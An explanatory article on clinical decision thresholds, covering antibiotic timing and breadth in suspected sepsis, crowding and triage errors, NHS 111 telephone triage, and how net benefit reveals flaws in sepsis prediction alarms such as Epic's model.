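Patients who probably had no bacterial infection died in hospital more often than infected patients (9.0% against 4.9%). Complications were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs are unlikely to explain the gap. Some patients in the first group may have had deadlier diseases. Doctors who had settled on sepsis may also have been slower to find the real cause, which would be a further harm of assuming the worst diagnosis.

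Any low treatment threshold means treating many uninfected people, so finding that one in three treated patients was uninfected does not by itself show that doctors treat too readily. The stronger criticism is that doctors choose drugs that are too broad, since four in five of the infected patients would have done as well with a narrower one.

Rhee and colleagues studied antibiotic use in 894,724 patients with suspected sepsis at 241 US hospitals between 2017 and 2021. They counted a drug as broad if it worked against MRSA, a form of staphylococcus that resists many antibiotics, or against *Pseudomonas*, another hard-to-treat bacterium. Doctors gave 65% of the patients at least one broad drug, but laboratories found a resistant organism in only 7.3% of all patients and 9.5% of those who received the drugs. For each patient with a resistant infection who did not receive the right kind of drug,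 about 50 patients without a resistant organism received a broad drug.

Doctors' choices were better than chance, since by these figures about 6.2% of the patients who received a drug against MRSA had it, compared with 1.4% of those who did not receive one. At 6.2%, the drug is worthwhile if withholding it when it is needed is at least 15 times as bad as giving it when it is not. Some resistant infections went undetected because nobody took a sample from the infected site, or because earlier antibiotics had suppressed the bacteria.

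The ratio of 15 to 1 is hard to reconcile with an earlier study, *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis* (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2020). Among 17,430 patients with confirmed infections, it found about 20% higher odds of death both when the antibiotics were too narrow and when they were unnecessarily broad. If both associations were causal, the two errors would be about equally bad and the threshold for giving broad antibiotics would be near 50%. But doctors give broader antibiotics to sicker patients, so the comparison has the same weakness as the studies of timing. Unnecessarily broad treatment was also associated with more kidney injury and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can multiply when antibiotics kill competing bacteria.

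Rhee and Klompas worked on all four studies, which makes the agreement between them less convincing. Prescott and colleagues put the share of patients initially treated for sepsis who turn out to have no bacterial infection somewhat lower, at 10 to 30%.

### Harm to other people

Kidney injury, allergic reactions and gut infections harm the patient who takes the drug, so they belong in H. Antibiotic resistance also harms other people. Each course kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread, so the drug may later fail for other patients.

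The treatment threshold leaves this out because B and H describe outcomes for one patient. Adding resistance to H would not quite fix the omission, because antibiotics promote resistance whether or not the patient is infected. If each course does harm E to other people, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H + E, which gives:

treat if p > (H + E) ÷ (H + B)

For the patient with the stiff neck, B is 45 and H is 2. If E is 1, the threshold rises from 4.3% to 6.4%. For a milder infection with a B of 5 and the same H and E, the threshold rises from 29% to 43%. Resistance therefore affects the decision most when the patient gains little from treatment.

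Nobody knows E precisely, and a doctor at the bedside has good reason to put the patient first. Regulators and guideline writers are in a different position because their rules affect hundreds of thousands of courses of antibiotics. Rhee and colleagues found that suspected sepsis accounted for about half of all days of broad-spectrum treatment in the hospitals they studied.

### Time limits in the 2026 guideline

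Prescott and colleagues set the time limit for antibiotics according to whether the patient is in shock and how likely sepsis is. They call sepsis "probable" when it is the most likely diagnosis and "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely.

| Likelihood of sepsis | With shock | Without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable | Antibiotics immediately, ideally within 1 hour | Antibiotics immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
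| Possible | Antibiotics immediately, ideally within 1 hour | Investigate rapidly, and treat within 3 hours if concern persists |
| Low | No separate time limit | Hold off and keep watching the patient |

These limits set a lower threshold for immediate treatment in patients whom waiting would harm more. Suppose a doctor can either give antibiotics now or investigate for three hours, after which every infected patient receives them. B is then only the harm caused by waiting. If Liu and colleagues' estimates are causal and each hour of delay is equally harmful, a three-hour wait adds 5.4 percentage points to the death rate in shock and 1.2 points in severe sepsis without shock. H depends on how harmful needless antibiotics are, expressed here as an equivalent rise in the risk of death.

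| Harm of needless antibiotics | Threshold with shock | Threshold without shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 points | 8.5% | 29% |
| 1 point | 16% | 45% |

At a 20% probability of sepsis, a patient in shock should have antibiotics immediately in every row of the table, but a patient without shock should have them immediately only in the first row. At 60%, both should have them immediately in every row. The guideline follows roughly this pattern but gives no numerical probabilities. If delay did no harm to patients without shock, which the ambulance trial cannot rule out, the doctor could always investigate them first.

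The guideline applies similar reasoning to ambulances. It suggests antibiotics on the way to hospital only when sepsis is probable or definite, blood pressure is low, and the patient will wait more than an hour for a hospital assessment. The panel chose this group because the studies with the highest death rates under usual care showed the largest benefits.

For drugs against resistant bacteria, the guideline panel asks doctors to weigh the likelihood of a resistant organism (p), the harm of leaving it untreated (B), the harm of giving the drugs needlessly (H) and the severity of illness. The panel suggests the drugs for patients at high risk of a particular resistant organism, such as those who have carried it before, and advises against them for patients at low risk.

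### Too much haste or too little

Critics of strict time limits point to studies of the period around SEP-1's introduction. According to Rhee and colleagues, several found that hospitals used more antibiotics without a corresponding fall in sepsis deaths. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of patients with suspected sepsis who received broad-spectrum antibiotics rose from 63.0% to 66.7%. The Infectious Diseases Society of America and other professional bodies have asked regulators to specify which patients need broad-spectrum antibiotics immediately, which can have narrower ones, and which can wait for treatment until more information is available.

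Rhee and colleagues do not blame the doctors, many of whom were following guidelines. *Clinicians' decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth* describes the same pressure in interviews with 24 British clinicians, who felt compelled to start broad-spectrum antibiotics because they feared missing sepsis and considered resistance and side effects the smaller risk. Labour can resemble early infection, and the clinicians lacked good evidence on which changes are normal.

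The guideline can also be criticized for making its one-hour limits strong recommendations when its panel rates the evidence for them as very low in certainty. A strong recommendation normally means that nearly all the patients it covers should have the treatment and that policy makers can use it to judge hospitals. For septic shock, the strong recommendation is still reasonable, because waiting could do much more harm than a needless dose. The case is weaker for probable sepsis without shock, where it depends more on the high likelihood of infection than on good evidence that an hour matters.

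Others worry that a three-hour allowance is too generous. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* reports that delay also made progression from sepsis to septic shock more likely. A patient who can safely wait on arrival may therefore move into the more urgent group before the test results are back, which is why the guideline recommends rapid investigation and continued monitoring. For hospitals that cannot readily run tests to exclude other causes, an international expert panel recommended antibiotics without delay for possible sepsis if concern about infection persists, because waiting would bring little new information.

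## Crowding: when caution for one patient delays another

A doctor who keeps a patient in hospital as a precaution uses a bed, a nurse's time and perhaps a place in the queue for the scanner. When there is enough of each for everyone, caution can harm only that patient, and H already includes that harm. Otherwise, somebody else waits longer. Crowding can harm someone in the same waiting room within the hour, whereas antibiotic resistance harms other people slowly.

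### The displaced patient

Let λ (lambda) be the benefit that the displaced patient loses. The loss is the same whether or not the first patient turns out to have the disease, so λ takes the place of E, the harm from resistance, in the earlier formula:

treat if p > (H + λ) ÷ (H + B)

For the patient with the stiff neck, B is 45 and H is 2. If λ is 3, the threshold rises from 4.3% to 5 ÷ 47, or 10.6%.

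| Loss to the displaced patient (λ) | Threshold | Lucid patient, about 5% | Confused patient, about 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | Treat | Treat |
| 1 | 6.4% | Do not treat | Treat |
| 3 | 10.6% | Do not treat | Treat |
| 10 | 25.5% | Do not treat | Do not treat, narrowly |

"Treat" here means giving antibiotics and a hospital bed. Giving the antibiotics alone displaces almost no other patients, so a doctor with no free bed can still give a first dose to a patient in a chair.

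If the displaced patient also has meningitis with probability q, then λ is q × 45 − (1 − q) × 2, and the formula gives a threshold of q. So when two such patients need the same bed, the doctor should give it to whoever is more likely to have meningitis, however low both probabilities are.

When scanners or laboratory staff are in short supply, each test can delay other patients, which raises R, the harm of the test. In the earlier meningitis example, testing was the best choice between probabilities of 1.2% and 39%. If each test also does 1 unit of harm to other patients, that range shrinks to between 3.5% and 13%, assuming that treatment doesn't delay anyone else's care. If the added harm exceeds about 1.3 units, testing is never the best choice.

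### How triage scales sort a queue

On the Emergency Severity Index, level 1 is for the most critically ill patients and level 2 is for others at high risk. The nurse divides the rest by how many kinds of hospital resource they will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. Blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids count as resources, but tablets and crutches do not. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2003 test at seven departments, in which hospitals admitted 83% of patients in the most urgent level and 4% of those in the least urgent.

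The lower levels therefore measure how much work a patient will require, which is a poor guide to the danger of delay. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* criticises the index for this and reports that 50 to 70% of patients are placed in level 3, where waits are long.

English emergency departments record urgency more directly, as immediate resuscitation, very urgent, urgent, standard or non-urgent. Patients in the "standard" group have problems that an urgent care centre could treat. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports the levels for about 16,000 people who went to an emergency department after phoning for advice. Nurses put 18.5% in the top two levels, 43.5% in the middle one and 38% in the bottom two.

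Any triage scale stops working if nurses mark too many patients as urgent. Suppose one doctor sees five patients an hour, and two of the people waiting have bacterial meningitis. If the nurse marks only those two as urgent, they wait 6 minutes on average. If the nurse also marks ten others as urgent, and the doctor sees the twelve in random order, the two with meningitis wait 66 minutes on average.

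Each extra person marked as urgent delays each of the two patients by 6 minutes on average. If their treatment loses half its effect every two hours, each loses about 1.5 of the 45 units of benefit, or 3 between them. This is one way to arrive at a λ of 3. If nobody in the waiting room were seriously ill, λ would be close to 0 and the nurse could be much more cautious.

Something similar has happened with children who come to emergency departments for behavioural or mental health problems. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* summarises a 2026 study in which nurses assigned 83.5% of these children to ESI level 2. When so many patients share a level, it gives staff very little help in choosing whom to see first.

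### Mistriage in 5.3 million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels assigned in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020 with what happened next. The study used rules to judge from the electronic record whether each level was correct. For example, a level 3 patient who needed a lifesaving intervention or one of a list of critical drugs was classified as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource was classified as over-triaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without knowing how the rules had classified them agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

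| | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 176,131 | 3.3% |
| Over-triage | 1,537,129 | 28.9% |
| Under-triage that Sax and colleagues considered meaningful | 57,794 | 1.1% |
| Over-triage that they considered meaningful | 373,958 | 7.0% |

The 3.3% looks small because most patients are not critically ill. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who needed the most urgent or second most urgent kind of intervention.

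These rules classify triage decisions in hindsight. A low threshold makes many over-triage errors inevitable, as with antibiotics for suspected sepsis, so the 28.9% over-triage rate does not show that nurses were too cautious. Some of the under-triage looks avoidable. The critical drug that under-triaged level 3 patients most often received was concentrated sugar solution, which treats low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients were taking diabetes medicines that can cause it. A warning on the nurse's screen could have raised their estimated probability of low blood sugar without delaying anyone else.

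Sax and colleagues also found differences between groups after adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. Patients from poorer neighbourhoods had a slightly higher risk too. The same groups had more over-triage, by 4.6% for Black patients. Nurses were probably judging these patients' illnesses less accurately, which a different threshold would not correct. If nurses had only used a higher threshold for rating Black patients as urgent, under-triage would have gone up but over-triage would have gone down.

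The study did not follow patients' outcomes, and hospitals have since received a fifth version of the index. MDedge reports that a companion study of more than a million children's visits found over-triage in 58.5% and under-triage in 7.4%.

### Unequal targets for trauma

Trauma systems decide which injured people go to a major centre with a full surgical team. The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for US trauma centres, has long accepted under-triage of up to about 5% and over-triage of 25 to 35%. It usually defines a severe injury as a score above 15 on the Injury Severity Score, which adds up the damage to different parts of the body.

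Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely hurt. Under-triage of 5% means 95 of them reach the major centre. If 35% of the people who arrive there do not need its care, the centre receives about 146 patients, 51 of them unnecessarily. The targets therefore allow about ten unnecessary journeys for each severely injured person who goes to the wrong hospital.

The imbalance exists because an unnecessary trauma team takes up staff time, while the lack of a needed one can lead to a death. The German study *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a finding that 30% of patients who met the criteria for a full team but did not get one died, compared with 21% of those who got one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and none of the under-triaged patients in the German study itself died. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 38 of 254 under-triaged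 patients died in 2023, but 37 of the 38 had been hurt in low-energy falls and nearly all were over 64. It is unclear how many of them a trauma team could have saved.

Real systems often miss both targets. In Norway, under-triage was 24%. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports over-triage of 81 to 95% at the four main centres. In the French Alps, according to *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients*, under-triage was 17.6% among patients with a severity grade under the regional system and 37.2% among those without one. Over-triage was 76.6% with a grade and 57.3% without, so much of the improvement in under-triage probably came from sending more people to the big hospitals, which is worthwhile while those hospitals have room.

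### Over-triage after bombings

*Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* explains that over-triage after a bombing takes surgeons and operating theatres away from people who would benefit more. In the formula, λ is close to 0 when a trauma team has nothing else to do. When twenty casualties arrive at once, λ can be larger than any benefit to someone with a doubtful injury.

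The usual evidence for this is a 2002 paper by the US trauma surgeon Eric Frykberg, which compared ten terrorist bombings. For each bombing, he calculated the over-triage rate (the share of casualties treated as critical who were not) and the death rate among the critically injured. The two rates rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92.

Ten events cannot show that over-triage caused the deaths. A larger explosion, or one that brings down a building, causes worse injuries and more confusion, either of which could raise the death rate. The bombings also happened in different countries and decades, and surgical care differed between them.

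The two rates are also linked by arithmetic, because both depend on how many casualties the researcher counts as critically injured. Suppose a hospital treats 40 people as critical, but only 20 of them are, and 4 of those 20 die. Over-triage is 50% and the death rate is 20%. If the records are vague and the researcher decides that 10 of the survivors were not critical, over-triage becomes 75% and the death rate 40%, even though the care was the same. Differences in record-keeping could therefore produce some of the correlation. The shortage of surgeons is a stronger argument for strict sorting after a bombing than Frykberg's graph.

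### A cautious script on the telephone

England's NHS 111 telephone line for urgent problems shows the daily effects of a cautious rule on a large scale. Its call handlers, most of whom have no clinical training, read questions from a program called NHS Pathways. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports 18.6 million answered calls in a year. Of the final recommendations, 12% were for an ambulance and 7% for an emergency department.

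In 2014, Anderson and Roland tested the script in *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred* by having four experienced general practitioners telephone 1,474 callers whom it would have sent to an emergency department. The doctors sent 27% there, directed 45% to an out-of-hours clinic or minor injuries unit, and advised the other 28% to look after themselves or do something else. The doctors cost £41,416 and might have saved emergency departments £52,528, but these figures leave out the cost of the appointments elsewhere. Anderson and Roland did not know what happened to the callers, so the study cannot show whether the doctors were right to be less cautious than the script.

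The larger study *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) examined 98,946 calls that clinicians, mostly nurses, had reassessed after the script. The clinicians downgraded 74% of the calls, including 92% of those the script had marked for care within an hour. They upgraded 12%, and were most likely to do so for chest pain and breathlessness, so a script that is too cautious overall can still underestimate how urgently particular patients need care.

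The 2025 study by Sexton and colleagues linked the same calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours.

| | Script | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for care within 2 hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Of these, admitted to hospital | 6,503 (9.2%) | 3,592 (18.0%) |

The clinicians' urgent list was therefore 50,444 callers shorter, and it included 2,911 fewer people who were later admitted to hospital. That is 5.8% of the difference, so about 16 callers were spared needless urgency for each admitted patient who lost the two-hour priority. Downgrading on this scale makes sense if losing that priority is less than 16 times as bad for an admitted patient as needless urgency is for another caller. In a quiet week, losing priority might be worse than that. Admission is also a rough measure of danger. Hospitals admitted 1,477 callers whom clinicians had thought could wait more than six hours, but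 sent 63% of them home within a day.

Sending an ambulance to most callers has similar results. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports on 12,653 callers with suspected COVID-19. Ambulances went to 95% of those who died or needed organ support and 83% of those who did not, or about seven patients in the second group for each one in the first. Even so, 3.5% of the callers who got no ambulance died or needed organ support.

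American nurse lines also use cautious software. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* that emergency physicians downgraded 34% of the 15,196 cases nurses brought to them and upgraded 10%. About a third of the downgraded patients came to an emergency department within three days anyway, and staff sent 92% of those home. The study did not measure deaths or missed diagnoses.

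Better telephone triage may do less for crowding than these figures suggest. Anderson and Roland calculated that NHS 111 sent only about 6% of the people who came to English emergency departments. Health Foundation's *NHS 111 understanding the impact on urgent and emergency care* suggests that a doctor's call mainly reassures parents who would otherwise have gone to a minor injuries unit, while very worried parents go to a major department regardless. Reviewers are also scarce, and according to NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement April 2025* (2025), services concentrate clinicians on the work with the greatest benefit, such as checking ambulance requests. HSJ reported that one ambulance trust began delaying some emergency dispatches by up to 23 minutes to make time for that check, and that ambulance journeys fell by 4% during the pilot.

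### Crowding and deaths

The size of λ depends on how much harm waiting does. Sax and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Guttmann and colleagues of patients who went home from emergency departments in Ontario. The study used the average stay of similar patients on the same shift, which depends more on how busy the department was than on any one patient. Comparing individual patients' waits would mislead, because staff see the sickest people first. When the average stay was six hours or more, the odds of dying within a week were 79% higher for sicker patients, and 71% higher for less sick ones, than when it was under an hour.

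A 2022 study of English hospital records by Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 admitted patients whose move to a ward was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

Both studies are observational. Departments are busiest during flu epidemics and staff shortages, which could raise the death rate in other ways, and the hospitals with the longest waits may give worse care throughout. In the winter of 2022–23, when ambulances took over 90 minutes on average to reach emergencies such as strokes, Pulse reported a warning from the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that delays could be killing 500 people a week. The same uncertainties apply to that figure. But it is hard to see how a 90-minute wait would not harm a stroke patient, and the sepsis studies also linked delay to worse outcomes in patients with shock.

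By a rough estimate, precautionary admissions for low-scoring patients with chest pain would cause as many deaths as they could prevent if one in twenty caused a delay of the kind that Jones and colleagues studied. One death in 82 delayed patients is 1.2%, and a twentieth of that is 0.06%. In Wang and colleagues' study, 0.06% of the low-scoring patients whom doctors sent home died within 30 days from any cause, so admission could have prevented at most that many deaths.

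### Who should count the other patients

Many doctors would say that they owe their effort to the patient in front of them, and that a full waiting room is the hospital's problem. There are good practical reasons for this view as well as moral ones. A doctor does not know λ, because it depends on people the doctor has not met. Patients will hide less from a doctor who is not weighing them against strangers. Individual doctors' judgements about capacity would also vary widely. In the 2023 study by Sexton and colleagues, the odds of an urgent decision were 55 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom, though all used the same software.

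But a hospital that ignores capacity still rations care. Basu points out that a system that refused to sort patients would still sort them by who arrived first or shouted loudest. Someone has to decide how to share ambulances and beds, and managers can see the whole queue. NHS Providers (2026) notes that the NHS has temporarily relaxed its target for reaching the second most urgent group of ambulance calls from 18 minutes to 30. The *Ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) asks services to handle more calls by telephone so that crews reach the sickest patients sooner.

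The two positions conflict less if capacity changes the threshold for acting but not the estimated probability. A doctor who privately lowers the estimated chance of meningitis from 10% to 3% because the ward is full distorts information that everyone else relies on. A department can instead agree in advance that on its most crowded days a lucid patient with a stiff neck gets antibiotics and a review in two hours, but no bed. The doctor then gives an honest estimate and follows a rule that colleagues can see and challenge.

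That division of labour does not suit a triage nurse, whose job is to compare patients, or a doctor with one free bed and two people who need it. When the other patient is known, ignoring capacity leaves that person out of the decision.

If a patient would have had a bed on a quieter night, clinicians should tell them so and give them a shorter list of warning signs and an earlier time to come back.

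## Measuring whether a cautious score or alarm does more good than harm

To judge whether a cautious rule is worthwhile, a department has to count the emergencies the rule catches and the false alarms it raises, then decide how many false alarms one caught emergency is worth. The two most common measures of a diagnostic rule leave out the second step.

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a rule classifies correctly. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 20 of them are severely ill. Rule A flags 19 of the 20 and 300 patients who are not severely ill. Rule B flags 15 of the 20 and 80 others. Accuracy is about 70% for rule A, 92% for rule B and 98% for sending everyone home. Sending everyone home scores highest because accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad.

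The other measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that no hospital would use. It also depends only on the order of the patients, so halving every probability that a program gives would not change it.

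### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure in 2006 that includes the value of each result. Suppose a rule correctly flags TP of n patients (true positives) and wrongly flags FP (false positives). Acting on the flags gains TP × B and costs FP × H. Dividing the difference by n and by B gives TP/n − FP/n × H/B. For a treatment threshold of t, H/B equals t ÷ (1 − t), so:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t ÷ (1 − t)

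At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit of rule A is 0.019 − 0.300 × 1/19, or 0.003. For rule B it is 0.015 − 0.080 × 1/19, or 0.011, which is equivalent to catching 11 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Sending everyone home has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Rule A | Rule B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | −0.014 | 0.006 | −0.089 |
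| 5% | 19 to 1 | 0.003 | 0.011 | −0.032 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Rule A catches four more emergencies than rule B but raises 220 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed emergency is more than 55 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below 1.8%. At thresholds below about 0.15%, flagging everyone is better than either rule. Many clinicians told Weinstock and colleagues that they would accept a miss rate of at most 0.1% for chest pain. If they meant that as a threshold, they would have to investigate all 1,000 patients.

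A decision curve plots the net benefit of each rule against the threshold, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, this avoids the full list of outcome values that a complete decision analysis needs, which is too unwieldy for everyday statistics. The reader still has to know which thresholds are reasonable, but if one rule is best across all of them, the exact threshold doesn't matter.

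A rule is better than flagging no one when its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is above the threshold. It is better than flagging everyone when the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is below the threshold. For rule B, these shares are 15.8% and 0.6%, so it is worth using at any threshold between them.

Choosing a cut-off without stating a threshold probability still implies one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) contrasts net benefit with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0.64 for rule A and 0.67 for rule B. It ranks rules in the same order as net benefit does when the threshold equals the share of patients who have the disease. Here that share is 2%, so using the index treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody has chosen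 that weighting.

### When a stated 5% is really 1%

Rules A and B could be the same score with two cut-offs. Suppose a hospital wants to act at a probability of 5%, and a well-calibrated score would flag rule B's 95 patients. If the score overstates every risk fivefold, a patient it puts at 5% has a real risk of 1%, and the hospital may flag rule A's 319 patients instead. Net benefit then falls from 0.011 to 0.003. The staff believe they are treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but they are in effect treating it as 99 times as bad. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients has not changed.

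Underestimating risk is more dangerous for patients than overestimating it. If the score halves every risk, a patient with an 8% chance of a severe diagnosis scores 4% and goes unflagged at a 5% threshold.

A model with a better AUC can have worse calibration. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) gave partly miscalibrated probabilities. A doctor cannot tell from those facts which model to use, but net benefit at the doctor's own threshold accounts for both discrimination, which AUC measures, and calibration.

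### The first Epic sepsis alarm

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic patient records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that calibration was also poor.

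*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the standard cut-off, the alarm caught 33% of patients with sepsis and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it flagged nearly a fifth of all patients, and that a patient's probability of sepsis fell only from 7% to about 6% when the alarm stayed silent. By the net benefit calculation, the alarm was worth using only for threshold probabilities between about 6% and 12%.

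Some of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects sepsis already, so an alarm that relies on the order can look accurate and still come too late to help.

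### Four hospitals, four cut-offs

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had adjusted it. The second version did better than the first at every site. For comparison, they set each site's cut-off to catch 60% of the patients with sepsis.

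| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Unflagged patients who had sepsis | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would give its staff many more false alarms if it used Michigan's cut-off of 14. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a probability. A hospital that wants to act at a 5% risk has to use data from its own patients to find the corresponding score.

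MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but Oregon's alerts were correct more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Wong and colleagues think that the alarm is better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient reaches hospital, and that complex patients at specialist centres are harder to assess. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

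Epic told TechTarget journalist Vaidya that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The 2026 results may also make the alarm look better than it is. Its developer advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the staff and the alarm missed was not counted as a miss. An alarm may also prompt a clinician to place those orders, and then be counted as correct because of them.

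### Counting patients or counting alerts

The second version recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so its results can be counted in two ways. The usual way counts each patient once, using the highest score shortly before sepsis begins for patients who develop it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A false alert on Monday is therefore not counted if the same patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alerts.

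Tuttle and colleagues compared this with a count of separate predictions, using a cut-off score of 25 and data from 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The program ran silently, so its alerts could not influence the staff. For each hour of each stay, they checked whether a high score in the previous two hours preceded sepsis in the next eight.

| | Counting each patient once | Counting each prediction |
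|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true one | 6 | 24 |

At a 5% threshold, the alarm is better than no alarm by the first count but worse by the second. The second count is closer to what a ward nurse experiences, though a repeat alert about a familiar patient probably takes less time than the first alert. These hospitals used the version without local adjustment. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of an adjusted version that found an AUC of 0.84 when counting predictions.

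The right threshold also depends on what the alert prompts. If a nurse looks at the patient, H is a few minutes of work, and 24 false alerts may be acceptable for one early warning. If the patient is given broad-spectrum antibiotics, H includes the harms of over-treatment, and the threshold should be far higher.

### One cut-off for different groups

At a cut-off of 25, the alarm in the Boston study caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The AUC was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75), so the AUC alone would not show that the alarm missed a larger share of their cases.

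A score of 25 may correspond to a higher real risk in young patients than in older ones, since 23% of flagged young patients had sepsis, compared with 14% of flagged older ones. If so, a lower cut-off for the young would catch more cases with relatively few false alarms, because fewer than 1% of young patients without sepsis triggered an alert. The difference in cases caught does not by itself show that the score is wrong for young people. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so even a perfectly calibrated score would put more of that group's cases above any fixed risk.

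Suppose a score is accurate for one group but reports half the true risk for another, and the hospital flags every patient whose score is 5% or higher. Patients in the second group are then flagged only when their true risk reaches 10%. The hospital is treating a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a false alarm in the first group but only 9 times as bad in the second, even though it applies one rule to everyone and nobody intended a difference.

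The remedy is to convert the score into a probability separately for each group, then apply the same probability threshold to every group. This takes a lot of data, and the Boston study had only 54 cases of sepsis in patients under 34.

Wong and colleagues checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found only those that followed the groups' rates of sepsis. They compared AUCs and typical scores, which would not reveal whether the same score means a different risk in two groups. Correcting the score doesn't help if the diagnoses in the records are biased. Sax and colleagues found more under-triage among Black patients. If clinicians also order fewer cultures for a group, some of its sepsis never enters the records, and a score that understates the group's risk will look well calibrated.

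### Whether alarms prevent deaths

Net benefit assumes that an alert leads to the right action and that the action helps. Only a trial can test these assumptions. The largest so far is SCREEN, described by Critical Care Reviews. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia ran an alarm on 60,055 ward patients between 2019 and 2021. It went off when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alerts were hidden from staff at first, and the order in which wards began to show them was random.

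The death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7 to 23% lower). Some adjustment was necessary because wards showed the alerts later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being right.

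Gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile* rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, and more patients needed dialysis. If the adjusted figures are right, the alarm prevented about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients and caused one or two extra infections. That would be a good trade-off, but the estimate of deaths prevented is much less certain than the raw count would suggest for a trial of this size.

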